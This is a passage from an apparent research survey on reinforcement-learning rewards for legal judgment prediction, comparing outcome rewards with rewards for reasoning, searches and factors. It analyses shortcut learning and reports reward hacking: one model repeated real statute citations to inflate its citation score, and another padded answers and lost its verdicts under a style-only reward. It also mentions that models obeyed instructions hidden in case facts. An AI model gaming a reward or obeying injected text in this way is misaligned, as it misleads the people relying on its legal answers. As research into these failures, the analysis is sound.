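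Within a group, a rollout that skips a difficult issue and dismisses the claim will score higher than one that raises the issue, misjudges it and orders payment. After many such groups, the model tends to stick to straightforward issues, without calculating that doing so raises its score.

This trade-off may be good for predicting orders, but it is bad for a lawyer, who needs to know which points the other side might raise. Lee and colleagues chose the 5-2-3 split, which gives the order half the points, because predicting the order is the basic task. They report no runs with other weights. They also found that putting relevant statutes and precedents before the question raised all three parts of the score, including coverage, without training. They suggest combining this with reinforcement learning, but didn't test the combination.

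### A reward for sentencing factors

LEGIT excludes criminal sentencing, where judges have the most discretion, but *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* covers it. Its model, built on Qwen3-8B, can search statutes, legal books, earlier judgments and sentencing guidelines. Before proposing a prison term, it lists the factors it considers relevant, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the list with the facts and scores it from 1 to 10. The list loses three to five points for a key factor that the facts contradict, and one to three for factors that rest on speculation. A grader that followed these rules would have deducted points for the invented surrender in the case of the neighbour's broken leg.

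The reward is 0.8 if the term falls in the correct class out of ten, plus up to 0.2 for the list of factors. The list therefore affects the ranking only between rollouts that both get the class right or both get it wrong. The grader isn't given the court's reasons and checks only whether the facts support each factor, whereas LEGIT's tree rewards a model for following the court's analysis.

The researchers compared the outcome reward alone with the outcome and factor rewards together on 1,698 criminal cases from a separate collection. The model started at 29.0% accuracy. After 140 training steps it reached 36.2% with the outcome reward alone and 38.4% with both, so the outcome reward alone produced about three quarters of the total gain. The version with both rewards was ahead by 1.1 to 3.9 points at all five checkpoints from step 40 onwards. Limiting the model's searches to statutes lowered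 its accuracy by 3.3 points, while removing the factor reward lowered it by 2.2.

The comparison also stops at step 140. The finished system scored 44.3%, and one pass through its training data takes about 257 steps, so much of its improvement probably came later, but there are no outcome-only scores from that period to compare. Between steps 80 and 140, the full system's accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but its F1 averaged over the ten sentence classes fell from 26.1 to 24.4, as the model got better at common sentences and worse at rare ones.

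Three legal experts rated the model's factor lists for 200 cases. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with one another, and those of the grader, Qwen3-32B, correlated at 0.59 with the experts' combined rating, so the grader agreed with the experts nearly as much as they agreed with one another. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at only 0.32 with the experts' combined rating.

### A reward for better searches

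*LegalEvolver* rewards another intermediate step, the wording of the model's searches. In one example, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A search for the elements of fraud returns little of use, because whether this is fraud or theft depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone. A better search includes the facts that the defendant borrowed the phone and ran off, along with the question of whether the victim gave up the property.

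The developers had Qwen3-8B attempt each case several times and asked a larger model to compare the searches in successful and failed attempts. The larger model turned the differences into written criteria for a good search, called rubrics, and then scored every search during reinforcement learning. After each round it revised the rubrics using attempts by the improved model. Success means matching the court's articles, charge and prison term, so the rubrics favour whatever kind of search tends to lead to the court's answer.

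In the ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, every version trained with reinforcement learning used the same cases and number of steps. The scores average the results for articles, charges and prison terms. Removing the rubric rewards lowered the scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the test set and the measure, while removing reinforcement learning entirely lowered them by 1.5 to 4.3. The outcome reward alone thus produced about half of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. On the F1 score for cases with one defendant, it added only 0.03 points to supervised fine-tuning.

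Two other ablations used simpler rubrics. When the developers kept the first set of rubrics throughout training, the model's accuracy on single-defendant cases was 60.03%, identical to the outcome-only version, and its F1 was half a point lower. A single general rubric for all searches did no better. On cases with several defendants, both beat the outcome reward by between 0.5 and 1.4 points. So on the easier, single-defendant test set, scoring the searches helped only when the rubrics were specific to the task and updated as the model changed.

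### Where the outcome reward held its own

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly comparing the two kinds of reward. Several of them also worked on LEGAL∆. They collected five models' answers to the same questions, had a large language model score them against written criteria, and trained a reward model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. The reward model has two versions, neither of which needs the correct answer. One judges whether an answer identifies the right people, facts, statutes and decision, and the other judges whether the reasoning is complete, ordered and sound.

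They then trained a supervised fine-tuned Qwen3-8B further, once with an outcome reward and once with the matching reward model. On the five tasks that Dai and colleagues had used, the outcome reward raised the average score from 60.6% to 60.9%, and the reward model raised it to 66.7%. The outcome reward had larger effects on individual tasks, in both directions. It raised the score for naming the right statutes from 75.5% to 80.5%, above the reward model's 78.6%. But it lowered accuracy in calculating sums of money from 81.8% to 75.8%, while the reward model raised it to 89.8%.

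On a set of 1,000 Chinese tort cases, the outcome reward raised the score for the final judgment, the part it rewarded, from 36.1 to 37.6. The score for identifying the dispute fell from 39.0 to 36.5, and the score for the legal basis fell from 39.4 to 37.9. The reward model scored higher than the outcome reward on all three, though it was still below the fine-tuned model on identifying the dispute. Overall, it scored only 0.4 points higher than the fine-tuned model.

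In LEGAL∆, the model trained with the plain outcome reward scored 79.8% at calculating sums, against 79.4% for the version with the confidence factor. This gap is too small to mean much, but the result shows that rewarding outcomes doesn't inevitably cause the fall in arithmetic seen in *LexReward*.

The table sets these experiments side by side. Scores run from 0 to 100, except for LEGIT's tree score.

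| Study | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | With reward for reasoning or searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Tree score, out of 10 | 4.02 | 4.31 | 4.77 |
| *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning* | Sentence class, step 140 | 29.0 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| *LegalEvolver* | Accuracy, one defendant | 58.8 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| *LegalEvolver* | Accuracy, several defendants | 61.3 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
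| *LexReward* | Average of five tasks | 60.6 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| *LexReward* | Reasoning in tort cases | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

The outcome reward's share of the total gain ranges from about 77% in the sentencing study to almost nothing in *LexReward*. The shares Kang and colleagues measured fall in between. Differences in earlier training probably explain part of the spread, since the sentencing model had no supervised fine-tuning and the *LexReward* model did.

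All four studies in the table also share a weakness. A larger language model shapes the extra reward and in effect passes on some of its own legal knowledge, whereas an outcome reward passes on only the court's answer. In *LexReward* the larger model scored the answers from which the reward model learned, and in the other three studies it grades the small model's work directly. The better results may therefore come as much from the larger model's knowledge as from rewarding reasoning. This objection applies least to LEGIT, since its graders compare the answer with the court's own conclusions on each issue. The trained models have only four or eight billion parameters, and a model that already knows as much law as its grader might gain much less.

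An unsuitable extra reward can also be useless or harmful. When Nigam and colleagues replaced their reward network with one trained on more legal text but not on their task, the model's outputs became generic or incoherent. Hu and colleagues found that a constant reward for citing statutes that exist rose from 0.54 to 0.93 during training, while the score for naming the applicable statutes went from 0.667 to 0.669.

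### The same comparison in arithmetic

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared an outcome reward with a process reward on arithmetic, where a program can compute both without a larger model as teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The outcome reward is 1 for the right final number and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for answers that run much too long.

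The model trained on outcomes solved 53.75% of the test problems, and the model trained on steps solved 63.73%. This suggests that small models gain from denser feedback whatever the subject, and it makes LEGIT's result easier to believe. However, the process reward partly depends on the outcome, because the last step of a worked solution normally produces the final answer. Like LEGIT's, these figures come from single runs.

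When the two rewards were mixed, the model scored 61.1% with 90% of the weight on the reasoning steps, 57.4% with half, and 49.3% with only 10%, which was worse than with the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted. Yet *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), which uses logic puzzles, found that a small share of process reward helped. Training on outcomes alone pushed the model's performance on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of an observation, below its level before training. Giving the reasoning steps 20% of the weight reversed the drop.

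The logic study rewards good steps only if the final answer is right, whereas Palandye and colleagues reward them regardless. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared these two rules while training models to grade other models' answers. The average score was 0.648 when process rewards depended on a correct outcome, 0.628 when they didn't, and 0.616 with no process reward. The legal systems in the table reward issues, factors or searches even when the prediction is wrong, and none of their developers compared this with the stricter rule. In law, though, the stricter rule would withhold all credit for careful reasoning whenever the court disagreed with the prediction, including when the court was mistaken.

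Better answers in arithmetic didn't come with better explanations. Palandye and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 45 problems and judged it logically well formed in 40% of cases for the outcome-trained model and 22% for the step-trained one, although their abstract claims that step rewards improved validity. The step-trained model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Its individual calculations could match the worked solution and earn reward even when the argument as a whole made no sense. With 90% of the reward weight on steps and 10% on the answer, the reasoning was well formed in 60% of cases.

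## Tests for shortcuts

In the arithmetic experiments, a small model could earn reward with an argument that made no sense. This is easier in law, because a dispute often has only a few plausible outcomes and the written facts may hint at which one the court chose. Some researchers have searched court data for such hints. Others have edited the facts of cases to see whether a model's answer changes when it should.

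### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model reasons soundly 40% of the time, which always leads it to the court's verdict, and otherwise guesses. If there are two possible verdicts and it picks each equally often, it matches the court through reasoning in 40% of its rollouts and through luck in another 30%. Lucky guesses then make up 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the rollouts that earn the reward. More generally, if s is the chance of sound reasoning and g the chance that a guess is right,

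share of lucky guesses = (1 − s) × g / (s + (1 − s) × g)

With 200 equally likely charges, about as many as CAIL2018 has, g is 1/200 and the share falls to 0.003/0.403, or 0.7%. On these figures, predicting the right charge would be good evidence of sound reasoning, but correctly predicting whether an appeal succeeds would be poor evidence.

But charges aren't equally likely. The ten most common make up 79% of the cases in CAIL2018, so the most common one must account for at least 7.9%. If the model named that charge whenever it guessed, at least 11% of its rewarded rollouts would be lucky guesses, or 27% if the charge covered a quarter of all cases. A model can also rule out charges before guessing. If the facts show that the defendant took something, and only theft and robbery seem to fit, the model is choosing between two verdicts and the share of lucky guesses is back to 43%. The number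 of charges in the criminal code therefore matters less than the number that still look plausible after a superficial reading.

GRPO gives a rollout that guesses the right verdict the same advantage as one in the same group that reaches it by sound reasoning. Over many cases, though, training gradually favours sound reasoning. In the example with two verdicts, sound rollouts always earn 1 and guesses earn 0.5 on average. A shortcut can last longer, because it may be right more often than the model's own attempts at legal analysis. Suppose the model misapplies the law in one case out of five, and nine out of ten cases in which goods go missing at night end in a theft conviction. Predicting a conviction whenever the facts mention "night" then earns more reward than attempting the analysis.

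*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* shows the effect of having few possible answers by checking both the answers and the reasoning of several models on two tasks. On 500 competition math problems, right answers with faulty reasoning were very rare. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, the reasoning was faulty in 26% of the right choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those by a model with seven billion parameters. Part of this gap may come from the way reasoning was checked on the second task. It counted as sound if it resembled a critique written by a person, so a model with a good reason of its own could fail.

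The low figure for mathematics may itself be too low, because a language model did the checking. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took mathematical solutions with valid answers and spoiled the reasoning, for instance by deleting an essential step or shuffling the order. They had nine models grade the results. GPT-5 marked down only 52% of the spoiled solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83%. The models often worked out the answer themselves, saw that it matched and accepted the solution despite its flaws. A group of 195 people, tested on easier problems, did almost as well at spotting the flaws (75%) as at solving the problems (81%). Language models also grade much of the reasoning of legal models, and they may be too lenient when an argument ends in the right verdict.

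### Hints in the facts

A judge usually writes the account of the facts after deciding the case, or at least with the decision in mind. Medvedeva and McBride pointed out in 2023 that judges publish as "facts" only the information that supports their decision. *LAR-ECHR* (2024), a test of legal argument based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, lists this as a limitation of its data. In the Korean insurance case, for example, the court mentioned that the dead man had fainted after drinking before because this supported its finding that he had an existing medical condition. Had the court concluded that he choked, it might have left the fainting out, so its presence hints at the result.

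Early data from the European Court contained cruder hints. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) describes a dataset in which inadmissible complaints, which the court rejects without examining their merits, counted as cases with no violation. Almost all of these texts opened with the same formula giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In the other cases, that information was in a separate section that the dataset left out. The paragraph numbers were also lower in the inadmissible cases. A model could therefore often predict "no violation" from the opening sentence or the numbering, without using the complaint itself.

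Even with the formulas removed, facts taken from a judgment may hint at its outcome. In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues trained models on documents written before the European Court's judgments, and the models did worse than with facts from the judgments. Some of that drop may have come from missing information, because early documents don't contain everything the court later considers. Such documents are also hard to obtain. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of freedom-of-expression cases, still takes its facts from the court's published decisions. Some of those decisions are older than the model's knowledge cut-off, so they may have been in its general training data.

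*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria et al., 2026) measured how much such hints help, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models predicted whether each claim succeeded, failed or ended in some other way, given a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome, but employment law specialists still found wording that gave away the result in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims.

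The researchers then had a language model pick out which of the 5,000 three-word phrases used by their best simple classifier seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". It picked 200. A classifier that used only those 200 scored 56.1 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the one that used all 5,000. Law doctoral students working from the same summaries scored about 51.

When Watson and colleagues retrained the classifier without the 200 phrases, it still scored 61.6. They conclude that court texts contain useful information even without the obvious giveaways. But subtler giveaways may remain, since deleting phrases doesn't undo the judge's choice of which facts to report. It is also uncertain which phrases belong on the list. A law professor and a doctoral student who checked 30 of them agreed on 73%, and the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. One listed phrase,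 "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of claim, which the claimant would have known before the hearing.

These classifiers only count phrases, and a reasoning model might use the text quite differently. But an outcome reward would still reinforce its use of the same phrases that give away the ruling.

Lee and colleagues drew on the whole judgment to build LEGIT, because the "Facts" section of a Korean judgment often omits circumstantial details needed to decide the issues. This made the cases easier to answer, and in a check of 50 training cases, 92% contained enough information to work out the result. But using the whole judgment can also hint at the result, because a detail that a court mentions only while explaining its conclusion is likely to support that conclusion. The check looked mainly for missing information, though the errors they list include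 descriptions that go beyond neutral statements of fact. Rewarding the model for covering the right issues doesn't remove these hints, because the model still reads the same facts.

The wording of Chinese criminal data can also reveal the outcome. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a new test from CAIL2018, and one of their first steps was to remove expressions that disclosed the outcome. Most developers who train on rulings don't describe such a step.

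Even when nothing in the input gives away the result, a model can also do well by learning which results are common. Xiao and colleagues' baseline showed how well a model can score with the common charges alone. Prison terms allow a similar shortcut. Half the sentences in Kang and colleagues' collection are seven months or less. Under their reward formula, a model that ignored the facts and always answered "seven months" would earn 1 when the court imposed seven months, 0.61 for six, 0.51 for nine and 0.29 for twelve.

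### Altered facts after training on rulings

If a model relies on such regularities, its answer should often stay the same when a decisive fact changes. Kang and colleagues ran this test on JPO, whose reward combines agreement with the court, the form of the reasoning and a set of consistency scores. In each of 500 test cases, their legal collaborators changed one fact, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the sum of money. The researchers counted how often the model's article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law required.

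The untrained seven-billion-parameter model responded correctly in 43% of cases, the fine-tuned model in 61% and the JPO model in 83%. This is good evidence that training on rulings can make a model more sensitive to the facts that matter, at least when the training also includes other rewards. The test doesn't show what an outcome reward does by itself, because it didn't include a model trained on that reward alone.

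A second result suggests that the fine-tuning examples matter at least as much as the reward. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on their teacher's early examples, which reasoned backwards from the court's decision, and kept everything else the same, including the full reward in reinforcement learning. The finished JPO model responded correctly in only 60% of the altered cases.

The test has gaps. It seems to count any shift in the right direction, whatever its size. If the laptop's value rose from 4,000 to 40,000 yuan and the predicted sentence rose from seven months to nine, the model would apparently pass, although the law requires at least three years for the higher value. The edited quantities also follow a simple trend in the data, in which larger sums and worse injuries usually bring longer sentences. And the researchers made no irrelevant edits, so a model that changed its answer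 after any edit could also score well.

The result shows that the answer depends on the facts. Kang and colleagues take it as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but a model could respond to the facts without using the reasoning it writes. To test whether the reasoning matters, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the answer changed with it.

They did include an outcome-only model in a different comparison. On 500 cases, GPT-5.2 rated the reasoning of several three-billion-parameter models from 1 to 5 for legal soundness, use of the facts and coherence. The fine-tuned model averaged 3.14, the model trained further with an outcome reward 3.36, and the JPO model 3.90. By this measure, the outcome reward improved the reasoning slightly. But the outcome-trained model also reached the court's result more often, and Sun and colleagues' findings suggest that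 a language model may rate an argument higher for that reason alone.

Another test uses unfamiliar kinds of cases, where a shortcut that works on typical cases should fail. Kang and colleagues collected 1,000 new cases with several charges and 800 with several defendants and tested the models on them without further training.

| Test cases | Charges (F1), fine-tuned | Charges (F1), JPO | Prison term, fine-tuned | Prison term, JPO |
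|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.871 | 0.928 | 0.422 | 0.551 |
| Several charges | 0.774 | 0.836 | 0.348 | 0.452 |
| Several defendants | 0.643 | 0.724 | 0.246 | 0.351 |

JPO's lead on the harder cases counts against the idea that its advantage came only from learning what ordinary cases look like. The scores also rule out the simple shortcut of naming a single charge every time. Naming one charge when the court found two or more can't score above 0.667. If the F1 is an average over cases, a mean of 0.836 means the JPO model named more than one charge in at least half of these cases. The steeper fall on cases with several defendants is unsurprising, since training never required the model to work out who did what.

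### Altered facts in other models

JPO's test covered only edits that should change the result. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sound legal model must also give the same answer when an edit is irrelevant. Irrelevant edits include changes to the defendant's gender, wealth or education, the order in which the text presents events, and references to statutes that don't apply. Relevant edits include changes to the amount taken, the defendant's intent, and circumstances such as self-defence or surrender. The paper reports that existing legal language models often reacted to irrelevant edits and confused similar statutes.

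Their measure for relevant edits has a weakness, because it counts any change of answer, even to the wrong one. Kang and colleagues are stricter and require the answer to move in the right direction. A good test would combine that requirement with irrelevant edits. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes one way to make such edits, by replacing a single fact in a real judgment and asking the model about each version separately, so that it can't compare them.

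Even a well-designed set of edits can give misleading results if the model has trained on edits of the same kind. Wang and colleagues built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese charges. In one case of each pair the facts establish the charge, and in the other a single change means that they don't. In the laptop case, for example, the man might have mistaken the laptop for his own. The model has to decide whether the charge is established, a yes-or-no question. After supervised fine-tuning on both halves of such pairs, an eight-billion-parameter model answered about 99% of new ones correctly.

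The researchers then tested the same model on cases from two other collections, which they had edited differently. In half of the new cases, they either withheld the decisive evidence or kept only the accusation. The fine-tuned model wrongly found the charge established in 94% of these cases from one collection and 97% of those from the other. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 85% and 63%. After fine-tuning, the model's overall accuracy was no better than chance.

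Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned shortcuts tied to the way they built the pairs. It may instead have learned a reasonable rule that was too narrow. In the training pairs, an unestablished charge usually came with a fact that defeated it, such as an honest mistake. A model that looked for such a fact would find none in a bare accusation and conclude that the charge was established. In either case, a near-perfect score on one kind of edit was almost no evidence of how the model would do on another.

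This was supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has the same effect. This objection also applies less to JPO, whose developers didn't train it on edited cases. But a model can learn little about missing evidence from rulings. CAIL2018 labels every case with a charge that the court applied, so a model trained on it gets little practice at saying that the facts don't support a charge. Correcting the habit can also cause the opposite error. When Wang and colleagues had the model criticise and revise its own answers, it made fewer false findings that a charge was established, but it also rejected many charges that the facts supported.

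*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tests the role of the law by replacing the statute or precedent named in a case with an unrelated one while keeping the facts fixed. The study covered seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and used each model's internal activity to track which verdict it leaned towards. When asked to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. Yet replacing it changed the verdict in at most 22% of cases on a test about American case holdings, and in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. The gap between naming the authority and relying on it remained in larger models and in a model built for legal reasoning.

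An unchanged verdict isn't always a fault, because a competent lawyer who saw a theft case with a provision on bigamy attached would ignore the provision and still conclude that it was theft. The stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Sadhu and colleagues hid an instruction in the facts. The five models they tested followed it in 73% to 96% of cases, so text with no legal force changed the answer more reliably than the law did. These results suggest that a model rewarded for naming the right article could learn to do so without using the article to decide the case.

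### Do JPO's consistency rewards help?

Kang and colleagues wanted their three consistency rewards to stop the model from jumping from facts to result. But a program computes all three from the case facts and the articles, charge and sentence in the model's final answer, without using its reasoning. The invented surrender in the case of the broken leg could therefore have affected these rewards only through the sentence.

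The first reward uses a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that predicts the article from the words in the facts:

P(a | F) is proportional to P(a) × P(f₁ | a) × P(f₂ | a) × …

P(a) is the share of past cases under article a, and each P(f | a) is how often one word from the facts appears in those cases. The reward is the average probability the classifier assigns to the articles the model named.

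This can reward the shortcuts that critics worry about. Suppose the theft article covers ten times as many cases as the robbery article, "night" appears in 30% of theft cases and 20% of robbery cases, and "pushed" appears in 2% of theft cases and 20% of robbery cases. If a thief pushes the owner of a van at night to get away, the crime is robbery. But the odds of theft against robbery are 10 × 1.5 × 0.1, or 1.5 to 1, so naming the theft article earns 0.6 and naming the robbery article earns 0.4. Without the word "night", the two would have earned the same.

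The classifier also discourages the model from naming a second article. Its probabilities sum to 1 over all articles, so the average for two articles cannot exceed 0.5. Suppose it gives Article 264 a probability of 0.9 and Article 25, on joint crimes, 0.05. Naming only Article 264 gives a reward of 0.9, and naming both gives 0.475.

The second consistency reward has the same bias. It uses a table that gives each cited article 2 points if it directly governs the charge, 1 if the connection is indirect and 0 if there is none, then divides the average by 2. Citing only Article 264 for a theft charge earns a reward of 1, and adding an indirectly related article lowers this to 0.75. The table has a legal basis, and it penalises real incoherence, such as a robbery charge supported only by the theft article.

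The main reward for matching the court's articles has the opposite effect. If format, articles, charges and sentence have equal weight in the main reward, a model that maximised its total reward in this example would add Article 25 only if it estimated the probability that the court had applied it to be above a threshold of nearly 75%. Without the consistency rewards, the threshold would be just over 50%. The finished model's most common error was omitting a secondary article, although the rarity of such articles in the training data could also explain this.

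The third reward is highest when the sentence equals the average for the charge, and falls as the sentence moves away from it:

S_CS ≈ exp(−(Ŝ − μ)² / (2σ²))

Ŝ is the predicted sentence, μ is the average sentence for the charge in the training data, and σ is the standard deviation. If theft sentences averaged 10 months with a standard deviation of 8, a prediction of 10 months would earn a reward of 1 in every theft case, however much was stolen. A prediction of 40 months would earn almost nothing, even if the court had imposed 40 months for a theft of goods worth 40,000 yuan.

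Matching the court's sentence usually earns more than matching the average. With equal weights inside the main reward, the correct 40 months would earn about 0.19 in total for the sentence, and the average of 10 months about 0.08. But when no rollout comes close to the court's sentence, GRPO can reinforce the usual answer over a better one. If one rollout predicts 10 months and another 16, the second is nearer to 40, but the first earns slightly more (0.082 against 0.078) because it matches the average.

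Kang and colleagues describe this reward as a measure of statistical plausibility and don't offer it as a guide to the right sentence. The correlation between their consistency scores and the experts' ratings doesn't show whether the reward encourages shortcuts. Most cases are typical, and in a typical case the usual answer tends to be the right one, so the scores would correlate with the ratings either way.

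The consistency rewards help the model match the courts. When the researchers removed all three, the prison-term score of the three-billion-parameter model fell from 0.536 to 0.481, and its F1 for charges fell from 0.921 to 0.908. The rewards may have taught the model to connect facts, law and sentence, or to fall back on the usual answer when unsure, which reduces the average error. The test with altered facts could help separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't run it on a model trained without the consistency rewards.

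## Reward hacking in legal models

JPO's consistency rewards could push a model towards the usual answer, but Kang and colleagues didn't test whether the model exploited them. In 2026, two other groups tried to detect reward hacking in legal models. One group kept the rewards for matching the court and added a reward for citing real statutes. The other rewarded only how closely the text resembled legal writing. By the end of training, both models earned far more reward but didn't apply the law noticeably better.

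### Repeating true citations

Language models often invent statutes, so one of the six auxiliary rewards in LABPO, the method of Hu and colleagues, checks whether the cited statutes exist. A program extracts every citation from the reasoning and looks for the closest provision in a database of real statutes. The citation counts as real if the name, the article number and the quoted wording all match. The reward is the share of real citations:

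R_real = real citations / all citations

The citation reward gives 0 to an answer without citations. To test whether a model would game this formula, Hu and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model in two runs. Both used the same data and kept the main rewards for the right result. The citation reward stayed on throughout one run, while LABPO could switch it off in the other.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Citation reward always on | Citation reward under LABPO |
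|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real citations (the reward) | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for naming the applicable statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the model learned to cite the same real statutes repeatedly, which raises its reward because the formula counts every mention. Suppose an answer in the laptop case cites Article 264 once and also cites an article that doesn't exist. Half of its citations are real, so it earns 0.5. If it cites Article 264 eleven times, it earns 11/12, or 0.92, even though the invented article is still there. With *f* false citations among *n*, the reward is 1 − f/n, which approaches 1 as the model repeats real citations.

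The averages in the table give a rough estimate of how much of the rise in reward came from padding. Before reinforcement learning, about 46% of the 3.18 citations per answer were false, or about 1.5. If the model had kept those 1.5 and only added real citations to reach a total of 12.46, the reward would have been 0.88. It was 0.934, which implies about 0.8 false citations per answer. So the model probably gave fewer false citations, but padding alone would have produced most of the gain.

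Training with GRPO can easily produce this trick. Suppose all eight rollouts match the court equally well, and each cites Article 264 and one invented article. If one rollout mentions Article 264 twice, it scores 0.67 on citations while the rest score 0.5. This small difference gives it an advantage of +2.65. The main rewards don't counteract this, because the extra mention doesn't change the result.

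Counting each statute only once would remove the benefit of repetition, but a model could still earn reward by padding its reasoning with real statutes that have nothing to do with the case.

LABPO instead limits how long the reward is active. It kept the reward on only while the model's best score on separate cases had risen by at least a set amount over the last four tests. It then switched the reward off and restored the model's best earlier version, which also discarded any padding learned since. Under this schedule, citations rose only to 4.27 per answer, and the score for naming the applicable statutes ended at 0.681.

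That is 0.012 above the run with the constant reward, a small difference that may partly be chance. The drop from 12.46 citations to 4.27 is much harder to attribute to chance. Some padding remained because the program checks for stalled progress, not padding. The program also needs a reliable score on the separate cases, and that score comes largely from comparing the model's answers with court documents.

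### Rewarding the look of legal writing

Hu and colleagues' model always had some reward for getting the law right. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, removed that reward entirely to see what the surface features of legal writing would produce on their own. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no question about American law, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The reward was

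r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three in either direction. The model's instructions were to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward didn't depend on the verdict or on whether the model gave one.

After training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% (chance level) to 7.2%. The average answer grew from 107 words to 193, and the average number of legal terms per answer rose from 0.09 to 1.08. The share of answers with a verdict line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and answers without one counted as wrong. Accuracy fell on all 16 kinds of question, and the trained model got nothing right on nine of them.

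The training logs suggest that answers lost their verdicts because the software cut off every answer at 256 tokens and the verdict had to come last. The length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which don't fit into 256 tokens. The average answer grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half.

Sahoo and Shenk say that they can't tell this crowding out from a learned reluctance to commit to an answer. Running the trained model again with a higher token limit would help separate the two, but they left that for later work. They offer a proof that never giving a verdict is the best strategy under their reward, but never answering scores strictly higher only when compared with short answers. The reward depends only on the three features, so a long answer with a verdict scores at least as well as the same answer without one, and the verdict line adds two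 words. Without a token limit, then, the reward doesn't favor omitting the verdict. With the limit, a rollout that keeps writing until the cut-off scores higher than one that stops early enough to conclude. Crowding out therefore seems the more likely explanation.

The experiment also leaves unclear whether the model kept its legal knowledge. When the trained model gave a verdict, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% comes from about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set only one of the trained model's five verdicts was right. The experiment was run once.

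The model also learned to produce case names. It produced twelve on the smaller test set. All passed an automatic check for plausible form, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Some of the others may be shortened versions of real cases. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that exist in a case database. Hu and colleagues' reward already used a database, which blocked invented citations but not repeated ones.

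Another recommendation is to add a reward for the right verdict, which would have to be worth at least an estimated 2 points. A bare "Answer: Yes" earns about −1.1 from the three features, while a typical long rollout late in training earns about 1.0, so with a smaller reward a short correct answer would still score lower than a long one with no verdict. Easier changes include asking for the verdict first and capping the length reward below the token limit.

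Their attempt to detect the problem automatically also failed. They designed a score for how lawyerly an answer looks, whether or not it is right, but it mostly measured length. After training, almost every answer scored near the maximum, so the score couldn't separate good answers from bad ones. LABPO's test on separate cases worked better because it measured something the citation reward didn't.

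### Why the ruling is harder to game

These tricks are less effective when the reward depends on matching a stored ruling. If the court's decision was "Article 264, theft, seven months", jargon and repetition won't make a wrong prediction match. The model can still match the court through a lucky guess or a shortcut in the facts, but its score rises only when its predictions get closer to the rulings. The rewards that developers add for the reasoning usually measure features that tend to accompany good reasoning, such as citations, key terms or the length of each step, and a model can produce more of these without reasoning better.

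The risk of reward hacking depends on what the added reward measures. A model could easily earn LexPam's bonus for mentioning liability and insurance by adding a stock sentence. JPO's reward for longer steps is capped and has a weight of only 6%, so padding earns little. Padding also earns little in LEGIT, where graders compare each issue with the court's conclusion, although that model learned to leave out difficult issues.

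Rewarding only the match with the ruling causes a different problem: it teaches a model never to express uncertainty. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that models guess because rewarding the final answer makes guessing better than giving up. The same applies to predicting charges. If the facts don't settle whether the thief pushed the van's owner, a rollout that states this uncertainty gets no reward for the charge, just like a wrong prediction, while one that guesses between theft and robbery is sometimes rewarded. Sahoo and Shenk's model ended up giving no verdict in nine cases out of ten, but a model trained only on outcomes would learn to give one every time.

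Search tools could also make a reward based on court rulings easier to game. Chinese judgments are public, and the sentencing model in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* can search earlier ones. If a developer accidentally left the judgment being predicted, or one against an accomplice, in the search database, the model could learn to look up the sentence. It would then match the court almost perfectly in training without getting better at predicting new cases.

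### Can a language model grade legal reasoning?

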